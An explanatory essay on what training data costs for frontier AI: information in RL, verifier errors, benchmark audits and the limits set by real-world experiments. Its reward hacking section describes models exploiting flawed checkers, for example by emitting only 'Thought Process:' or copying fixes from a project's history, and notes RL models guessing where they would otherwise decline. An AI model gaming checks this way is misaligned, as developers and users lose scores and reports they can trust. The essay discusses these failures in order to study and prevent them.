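In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that RL gives a model very little information for the computing it uses. He begins with pretraining. A model's vocabulary has about 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits of information (2¹⁶ is about 65,000). Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can already predict much of the text, so it gains only about 3 bits per token.

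As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store roughly 3×10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token, which suggests that pretraining uses much of the available information.

In RL with a simple pass or fail, the model learns at most one bit per rollout. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, and a later version used about 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. On tasks that take a person an hour or more, a rollout might need a million tokens, which would make the ratio a hundred times worse. Ord estimates the overall reduction at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on task length.

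One bit is the maximum, and the model receives it only if success and failure are equally likely. For a pass rate p, the average information is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Each rollout gives 0.12 bits of information at a pass rate of 1 in 64, and 0.0015 bits at 1 in 10,000. At $7.50 per rollout, a bit costs $7.50 at a pass rate of 50%, about $65 at 1 in 64 and about $5,100 at 1 in 10,000. The hardest problems are therefore an expensive source of information as well as of right answers.

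Ord lists several reasons why these ratios may exaggerate the difference. They compare the most a model could learn from each kind of training, and it may learn less than that from either. A verifier can provide more than one bit by giving partial credit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Most importantly, some bits are more useful than others. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever is.

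The amounts of raw and useful information can differ greatly. If a model solves a task once in 64 attempts, a model that always solved it but otherwise approached it the same way would differ by only log₂ 64 = 6 bits on that task. The first model already has the skill in some form, and training only has to make it reliable. This helps explain how RL has achieved so much with so little information.

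The one-bit limit also depends on the method. AlphaGo Zero learned from the search results for every move as well as from the outcome of the game. With 362 options on each turn, a single move could provide up to 8.5 bits. Training a language model on each token of a carefully worked answer can provide similarly detailed information, but a person or a machine has to produce that answer first.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information affects the breadth of a model's skills more than their depth. RL can make a program superhuman at one thing, but DeepMind found that training on one Atari video game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, improved models at thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. If Ord is right, a developer can produce superhuman skill by search but has to pay for each field separately.

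### How far more RL goes

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the returns on RL with the returns on longer thinking, using two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. Increasing the computing for RL about a hundredfold raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while increasing the computing for each answer a hundredfold raised it from about 20% to 80%. The charts plot computing on a logarithmic scale, and the second line is nearly twice as steep, so matching the effect of 100 times more thinking would take about 100² = 10,000 times more RL.

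In a later chart for o1 and its successor o3, the score similarly rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. The first chart implies a gain of 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, and the later one implies 15.5. At those rates, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 to 7,000 times as much RL compute, so Ord's figure is rounded up somewhat.

Developers could accept such poor returns because they started from very little RL. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 multiplied RL computing by ten but raised the total cost of training by only about 10%. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Such increases in cost would limit how much further RL can drive progress.

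But a developer pays for RL once and for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so cutting that bill by two-thirds would have saved about $1.6 billion. The extra RL would pay for itself within those six months if the original RL run had cost less than about $176 million. For a model used only to solve a few open problems, longer thinking is more cost-effective.

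Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000, which rests on a few points from charts without full labels. Outsiders also don't know the details of the training. But Ord found a version of the o1 charts that confirms the hundredfold range, so the missing labels are less of a problem than the small number of points.

Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In one study, a newer method called Scaled RL gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in computing. Doubling the slope would remove Ord's gap, because 100 times more RL would then achieve as much as 100 times more thinking. The study used far less computing than o1 or o3, so its result may not carry over to frontier models. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part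 of the cost, and methods have plausibly improved since.

Epoch AI also notes that the cost of an attempt of a given quality falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

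At that rate, a result that costs $75,000 today would cost between $7,500 and $15,000 in a year, even if the pass rate stayed at 1 in 10,000. The pass rate would probably rise as well. By then, though, the developer would want answers to harder problems, which could cost as much as before.

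## Checking the answers: what verification costs

A search yields training data only if a verifier can pick out the right answers. The prices per success so far are for a verifier that makes no mistakes, but real verifiers make some. Rejecting a right answer wastes the attempts that led to it. Accepting a wrong answer is usually worse, because the developer then trains the model on an error. This problem grows as tasks get harder.

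### Why harder tasks need better verifiers

Suppose that a share p of attempts is right, and that the verifier accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to a verifier that accepts every right answer (s = 1) and 1% of wrong ones. The last column shows the highest share of wrong answers it could accept while keeping 90% of the accepted answers right.

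| Pass rate (p) | Accepted answers that are right | Wrong answers it could accept, for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 1 in 81 |
| 1 in 64 | 61% | 1 in 567 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 90,000 |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. But at a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, there are 9,999 wrong answers for each right one, and a verifier that accepts 1% of the wrong answers will accept about 100 of them.

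Rejecting right answers raises the cost of the data without adding wrong answers to it. If s, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, falls from 100% to 50%, the developer needs twice as many attempts for each usable answer.

Even an imperfect verifier can save a lot of expert time. Suppose an expert costs the developer $150 an hour and takes an hour to review an answer. At a pass rate of 1 in 64, reviewing every attempt would cost $9,600 per right answer. If the verifier in the table filters the attempts first, the expert reads only 1.6 answers for each right one, which costs about $240. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, the expert reads about 101 answers for each right one, which costs about $15,000, while the attempts themselves cost $75,000. But a research-level proof may well take ten hours to review, which would raise the cost of the reviews to $150,000, twice that of the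 attempts.

Combining several cheap verifiers helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models tend to. Two verifiers that each accept 1% of wrong answers would both accept only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, nine leading models used as graders were worth only about two independent votes.

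### The main kinds of verifier

The table lists verifiers roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Verifier | What it can check | Cost per answer | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker or program tests | A known answer, or a program's behaviour on chosen inputs | A little computing | Rejects unusual right answers, or misses untested errors |
| Proof checker such as Lean | Every step of a formal proof | Little to run, but possibly a lot to write the formal proof | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
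| Grading model with a rubric | Almost any text | A few cents for a short verdict | Accepts wrong answers |
| Expert review | Work in the expert's field | About $150 per reviewer per hour | Overlooks flaws |

Reliability follows a different order. Lean is the most reliable for what it can check, and grading models are often the least.

An answer checker compares the model's final answer with a known one. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject a right one written in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86 to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58% in general science. Better software can fix many of these errors. A more basic limitation for superhuman data is that someone must already know the answer.

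Program tests don't need a known solution, but they check only the cases someone thought to include. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. In another study, a program searched for wrong fixes that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Lean leaves much less room for error. It can show that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that made 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and others that nobody could prove. The main cost is translating an argument into Lean.

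Grading models can assess work that has no single right answer. A 2,000-token verdict costs three cents at $15 per million tokens, plus the cost of reading the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that these models tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one grading model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those error rates, if 1 in 64 answers were right, only about 4% of the accepted answers would be right.

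A grader's error rates also depend on the model it is grading and the difficulty of the problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These errors are a serious obstacle to producing superhuman data, which require strong models and hard problems.

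A better grader cannot make up for a bad rubric. In one experiment on medical questions, models scored 35.9 when trained with rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0 when trained with rubrics that people or models wrote without them.

### What careful checking costs

Benchmark builders have published audits that help estimate what it costs to get tasks and verifiers right. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. If we assume each review took an hour and cost $150, the reviews cost about $765,000 in total, or about $1,500 per problem kept.

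Many faulty tasks still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the instructions. In another, the instructions described one bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

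The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the remaining tasks probably have fewer flaws of this kind. But a developer needs difficult tasks for a strong model, and can easily mistake broken tasks for difficult ones.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 27.4% of the 731 to be broken, while five engineers who reviewed each flagged task put the share at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they also include tasks whose tests are too lenient.

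The best models had nevertheless scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, and copying may explain some of the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

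FrontierMath has also had many errors, although experts wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, leaving 338 problems in the full set. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so checking the answers by hand is expensive too.

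Training tasks need similar care, but developers use far more of them. Five one-hour reviews would add $750 to a task that costs $200 to $2,000. At that rate, reviewing the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek used would cost $18.5 million.

AI can do some of this work. OpenAI's agents found fewer faults in SWE-Bench Pro than the engineers did, but "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. But in the same study, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected a correct solution.

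### Training on unchecked answers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested whether a verifier could prevent model collapse, the decline in performance that training on model output can cause. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which a conventional program can work out exactly, then had it generate answers for training a new model.

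The first model could often produce a good answer but not identify it. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was right for only 19.2%.

A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the first model, despite having 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. A much weaker verifier, which accepted all the right answers and about half of the wrong ones, was roughly enough to match the first model.

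Feng and colleagues also proved a theorem for simple classifiers with two possible labels and unlimited data. Training succeeds completely if the generator's error rate is below

1 ÷ (1 + f/s)

The model learns the opposite of the truth when more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. For a verifier that accepts every correct answer (s = 1) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 1%), this threshold is a pass rate of about 1 in 101, so filtering would work at a pass rate of 1 in 64 but fail at 1 in 10,000.

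Training on real tasks can tolerate more wrong answers. In the eigenvalue experiment, only about a third of the answers that the weak verifier accepted were right. The wrong answers differed from one another and some were probably close to correct, so they didn't all train the model toward the same error.

A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had a Llama-2 model summarise news articles and compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on the Llama-2 summaries that Llama-3 rated most likely worked no better than training on a random selection. Training on Llama-2's own selection produced a better model than the original, perhaps because that selection favoured examples that were easy to learn.

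### How much error reinforcement learning tolerates

Several studies had suggested that RL works almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that this evidence was flawed because at least 16% of the answers labelled as wrong in one influential dataset were right. They removed these and trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on the remaining 12,769 problems.

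Training only on wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than training on right ones. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the loss was only about 1.5 points. The wrong answers were mistakes the model itself had made earlier, so training rewarded errors it was already inclined to make.

Ordinary human errors also made models much worse. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals than on the corrected versions. One person proposed each correction and a second verified it. If each spent half an hour per example at $150 an hour, the work would have cost $90,000, or $150 per example.

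Random errors seem to matter less. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 small programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts. When they reversed 20% of groups, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without reversals, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. If q is the chance of a reversal, the average update still points in the right direction, but its strength is multiplied by 1 − 2q, which leaves 60% when q is 20%.

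Errors in individual rollouts or tests did more harm, with a 10% error rate lowering the best score by about four points. Replacing the tests with a 4-billion-parameter grading model reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.704. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the best score was 0.871. Each grader result comes from a single run. All three researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data.

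According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), when a verifier's errors are random, the model learns if J = s − f is positive, but more slowly as J shrinks. It learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. A verifier with s = 1 and f = 1% has a J of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. This seems to contradict the earlier result that only 1% of the answers it accepts are right when the pass rate is 1 in 10,000.

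This is because RL compares answers and does not simply copy the accepted ones. At that pass rate, about 47% of groups of 64 attempts contain a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, while only 0.6% contain a right one. If the accepted errors have nothing in common, their effects largely cancel out over many updates, though most of the computation is wasted. If they share a feature that the model can reproduce, the model learns to produce it.

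RL also has drawbacks that a training score may not reflect. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often become less willing to decline a question. In one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's V3 left 480 unanswered, but its RL-trained successor R1 left only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, but only modestly accurate on the additional ones it answered. A verifier that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing, because a guess may be right.

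Tu and colleagues also found that reported gains often shrink when the original model gets as many attempts as the trained one. Two models' published scores on the AIME contest differed by 6 to 8 points from their scores in standardised reruns. To learn whether a batch of training data was worth its price, a developer therefore also has to pay for repeated, matched tests.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model fixing a bug might look up the solution or find the programmer's later fix in the project's history. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One founder said that checking for it "takes many many iterations".

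Training is good at finding flaws in a checker because the model tries each task many times and training reinforces whatever scores well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems accept any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another experiment, a grader tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the model's answers were only the words "Thought Process:".

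Models don't exploit every flaw in a verifier. In the arithmetic experiment, the model didn't use a trick that worked only half the time. In another study, lenient programming tests inflated the training score but left performance on new problems unchanged. A developer can't easily tell in advance which flaws will matter, so each training run is also a test of the verifier. If a run reveals a serious hack, the developer has to fix the task and train again. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task covers five training runs, so repeating one run would cost about $480 for each affected task.

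Repairs also tend to be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that one team trained a grader to reject the tricks that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses the team had seen. A new search still found tricks that worked on 9 to 31% of attempts. On tasks where a model uses software tools, stricter graders did better, cutting successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of legitimate success.

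Another remedy is to use a trusted verifier for part of the training. In the arithmetic experiment, the trusted verifier had to check every second training step to prevent collapse. If a step covers 64 questions with 16 attempts each, an expert who charges $100 per answer would cost $102,400 per step. Checking half the steps of a 100-step run would cost about $5.1 million.

Hacking can also spread through the data. In one study, only 1.2% of the records used to prepare six models for RL contained hacking, but two of the models began to hack within 100 training steps. Developers who reuse old rollouts therefore have to check how each rollout got its score.

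### Formal proofs and expert review

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) includes a Lean certificate for formally checking each result. The model wrote these certificates after finding the solutions, and OpenAI's cost estimate of $2,000 doesn't seem to include them.

OpenAI's entries for First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, had to be ordinary mathematical arguments. The company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

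The same difference matters for the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. If a proof has a Lean version, a mathematician mainly needs to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. If it doesn't, a specialist has to follow the whole argument. At ten hours per proof and $150 an hour, reviewing 700 proofs would take 7,000 hours and cost $1.05 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, but only a few people know each subject well enough to review the proofs.

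Those people may already have more to read. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. These figures don't measure reviewers' workload. An acknowledgement may only mean that AI helped with the wording, and just 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Is checking easier than solving?

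Davidson's case for superhuman data depends on answers being easier to check than to find, and Feng and colleagues make the same assumption. This is clearly true of formal proofs, which a computer can check in a small fraction of the time it took to find them. It is also true of many programs if someone has written good tests, but the audits show that even there, defining success can take a lot of expert work.

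The claim is weakest for research judgement, such as deciding which experiment to run next. A good choice can fail through bad luck, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. A developer can ask experts to grade the choices, but this teaches the model to match their opinion. Although experts can often recognise a better proof than they could have written, they may mistake a better judgement than their own for an error.

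Strategies are similarly hard to check, because luck and other people's decisions affect the outcome. Suppose a new business strategy raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,600 trials each of the old and new strategies, or 3,200 in total. Playing 3,200 games of Go would have cost AlphaZero's developers about $25 at the prices in the previous section, but no company can launch 3,200 products to compare two strategies.

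Long projects provide very few chances to judge whether the work is good, and each comes late. One researcher told Barber and Denain that among the many programs that pass their tests, some make better engineering trade-offs than others. The difference may not show until someone has to change the program months later.

Grading each step separately would give quicker feedback, but the grader must predict which steps will prove useful. Such graders already have difficulty with mathematical reasoning, where each step has a fairly clear meaning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned to score well with such a grader, but 43% of the improvement disappeared when the researchers reworded its answers.

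## Experiments and waiting time

Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new drug will work, or which mixture of chemicals will yield the most protein, because neither experts nor computer programs can predict the results with certainty. These experiments take time as well as money.

### Why more trials don't always save time

The cost of experimental data depends on how much each trial costs, how many can run at once, and how long one takes. Suppose a project has R rounds, and each round consists of n trials that last a time t. If a laboratory has room for m trials at once, the project takes

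T = R × t × ⌈n/m⌉

where the brackets mean that n/m is rounded up to a whole number. Ten rounds of 100 six-week trials take 120 weeks in a laboratory with room for 50. Doubling the room cuts this to 60 weeks. Doubling it again saves nothing, because each round still has to wait for the results of the one before.

A rich developer can sometimes skip a round by trying every combination at once. The table assumes ten options per round and a cost of $100 per trial.

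| Rounds merged into one | Trials if run in sequence | Trials if run all at once | Cost of running all at once | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | $10,000 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | $100,000 | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 | $10 million | 24 weeks |
| 10 | 100 | 10 billion | $1 trillion | 54 weeks |

Merging two or three rounds may be worth the money, but merging ten is not feasible. Rounds also cannot be merged if nobody can list the later options until the earlier results suggest them, or if a round needs the physical product of the last one, such as seeds from the previous harvest. Such a chain takes 60 weeks at any budget.

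A single trial can take a very long time. In an example from Transformer, even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

### The Protein Data Bank

DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, on structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. SemiAnalysis puts the number of structures used at 170,000. According to *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, an article on the archive's European branch, AlphaFold would not have been possible without these structures.

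*Impact*, a page by the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost over $20 billion, assuming an average of $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. A 2017 economic analysis put the cost at $12 billion. RCSB PDB has since raised its estimate to more than $23 billion, which fits the count of over 230,000 structures in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (Liang and Zardecki, 2025). At an average of $100,000 each, AlphaFold's 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion.

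That is somewhat less than the $24 billion it would cost to have people type Llama 3's training text at very low wages, but it buys far fewer examples. One structure costs the same as 50 to 500 training tasks at current prices. The total depends heavily on the assumed average cost per structure, and a developer starting from nothing could probably choose a smaller and more useful set. As with web text, though, DeepMind didn't have to pay for the original work.

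The archive grows by nearly 10% a year, or about 23,000 structures, which would cost $2.3 billion at the same average of $100,000 each. Most structures can be determined independently of one another, so more laboratories could produce more of them at the same time. The main obstacles to a second archive of this kind would be money, equipment and trained staff.

### An automated laboratory

Experiments that build on one another are harder to speed up. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to find a cheaper way to make protein without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients.

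GPT-5 proposed recipes, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients in plates with 384 wells, usually left the mixtures for 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

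OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that its result covers only one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced visible amounts of only six in a standard test.

The chemistry accounted for little of the waiting. Six 20-hour incubations add up to five days out of six months. The robots needed longer because they couldn't run every plate in a round at once. Staff also had to fix ingredients that were forming solids, order new ones that GPT-5 had proposed, and improve the DNA and the cell extract. The last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. Better organisation could shorten such a project considerably, at least until the 20-hour incubations became the main limit.

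Ginkgo Cloud Lab's public prices are $39 per sample for its simplest protein test and $199 per sample for a test to optimise production, with results in 5 to 11 days. At those prices, a customer would pay roughly $1.4 million to $7.2 million for 36,000 samples, though an order that large would surely get a discount.

The ingredients alone cost much less. The earlier record recipe costs $1,676 per litre, so a 20-microlitre well costs 3.4 cents. At four wells per recipe, 36,000 recipes would cost about $4,800. This estimate excludes plates, robots and staff, and many of the early recipes were probably more expensive.

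These tests are cheap by the standards of biology. SemiAnalysis says a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum. That contrast holds for short coding tasks, but Erdil and colleagues estimated that 64 long attempts would cost $480.

### Robot demonstrations

Developers usually train robots on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation). These are human-level data, but they show what it costs to collect data with physical equipment.

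*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates that Chinese companies spend 740 to 4,800 yuan (about $105 to $690, assuming 7 yuan to the dollar) to produce an hour of usable data. They sell it for 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $70 to $140). The cost varies so much mainly because robots are often idle. At the developer AgiBot, a busy station produced about 36 minutes of data a day, but the average across the building was about 7 minutes. These figures are approximate because they come from press visits and the newsletter's assumptions.

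Teleoperation needs a robot and at least one person for every demonstration, which limits how many can run at once. Filming people at work needs no robot, so more people can record at the same time. The table of datasets in *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes DROID, for which 50 people collected 350 hours of robot data in a year, and Egocentric-100K, for which 14,228 factory workers with head-mounted cameras recorded 100,405 hours. Both average about seven hours per person, so Egocentric-100K is nearly 300 times larger only because more people took part.

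Filming also produces more demonstrations per hour of work. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), an hour of one person's time yielded 38 demonstrations by teleoperation and 214 by filming. Human video can also be good training data. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then gave both the same further training on robot demonstrations. The model trained first on video had a success rate 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. But the researchers had to filter the video carefully and estimate the workers' hand movements from it, and the model still needed robot data to learn to control a robot.

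### Self-driving cars and the cost of safety

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that contact with the real world limits the speed of AI progress. According to Transformer's summary, the cars improved through a feedback loop much like AlphaZero's, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems slowed each round.

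AlphaZero could begin with random moves and lose millions of games, but a self-driving car's developer has to make it fairly safe before it collects much data on public roads. Each new generation of software then needs field trials to gather data for the next, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. Some problems appear only in these trials, such as when Waymo's self-driving cars filled a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has faults, which would cause further delay.

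Data can accumulate quickly once a system is safe enough to expand. In February 2023, Waymo announced its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million, doubling about every five months on average.

But serious crashes are so rare that even this much driving provides little evidence about them. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days and have 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would. These figures imply that Waymo's cars have such a crash about once every 50 million miles, or once every three months. If a new version halved that rate, Waymo would need several years at its current scale to confirm the improvement from these crashes alone. A larger fleet would provide the evidence sooner, but it would expose more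 people to the new version before anyone knew how safe it was. Minor collisions and reconstructions of past crashes provide faster but less direct evidence.

Driving supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument unusually well. Mistakes in many office tasks do little harm and are easy to reverse, so companies can test AI systems on them much sooner. The argument applies more fully to medicine or power grids, where a failed trial can hurt people, as it can in driving.

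### Machine-learning experiments

Experiments on AI systems run in software, so their main cost is usually computing. They also don't need new data every time. Davidson points out in his Forethought article that researchers can run more and more experiments on the same dataset.

A developer can also shorten a single training run by paying for more chips and dividing each training step among them, but the steps still have to run one after another. Suppose a rollout uses 500,000 tokens and the model generates 100 tokens a second, so the rollout takes 83 minutes. An RL run with 1,000 steps that each wait for a full set of rollouts then takes 58 days, whether a step has 64 rollouts or 64,000.

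Some developers avoid part of this delay by updating the model while the slowest rollouts are still running. SemiAnalysis reports that this can double the number of steps in the same time, which would cut the 58 days to 29. Faster chips would also shorten the delay. Running more rollouts on the same chips lengthens it because each rollout takes longer.

Researchers can run many small experiments at once and get results quickly, but the results may be misleading. As Davidson notes, some improvements work better in models trained with more computing and data, so a small test would underestimate them. If a realistic test takes two months and each design depends on the last result, a developer can complete only six tests a year. Buying more chips lets the developer test more designs in each round, but it can shorten the rounds only so far because training steps must run in sequence.

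### Simulation

Simulation replaces slow physical trials with computation. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), people took about two hours to record 150 robot demonstrations by teleoperation. A simulation produced 2,000 in two and a half hours, with about one minute of human work.

Demonstrations that are quick to produce are not always useful. *DREAM* (2026) compared up to 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 teleoperated ones on a fruit-packing task. One robot model succeeded 86.7% of the time with the simulated data and 80.0% with the teleoperated data. Another succeeded only 6.7% of the time with the simulated data and 26.7% with the teleoperated data, and using more than 500 simulated demonstrations did not improve its results. The simulation also took 95 minutes to prepare, so it saved time only after 168 demonstrations.

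Simulation works best when people already know the rules and can compute their consequences, as in Go or when a robot moves a solid block. It is least reliable when the experiment is meant to discover the rules. Sceptics quoted by Transformer say models can't generate realistic data about messy situations until they have learned from real data about them.

AlphaFold shows that a field can overcome this problem after enough experiments. Liang and Zardecki report that RCSB's website now offers over a million predicted structures alongside the measured ones. A predicted structure costs far less than the $100,000 for a measured one, and may often be good enough. But these predictions exist only because biologists had already produced the expensive data, and the website still labels which structures are predicted.

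Even an imperfect simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed. SemiAnalysis reports that Periodic Labs, which is trying to build an AI scientist, plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators before trying them in the laboratory. This saves money if the simulators reject mostly bad ideas, but if they also reject surprising ideas that would have worked, the company won't discover the error because it will never test those ideas in the laboratory.

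### Learning from products and choosing better experiments

A product that people already use can supply data while it earns money. Waymo's passengers help pay for the miles it learns from. SemiAnalysis reports that data from users helped Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, train competitive models without the resources of a large AI laboratory. Getting started is difficult because customers won't use a product that fails too often. Ordinary use also produces many more examples of routine work than of rare or difficult cases.

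Choosing better experiments can reduce the number of rounds that must be run in sequence. If each round takes six weeks, a developer that learns enough from each one to finish in five rounds instead of ten saves 30 weeks.

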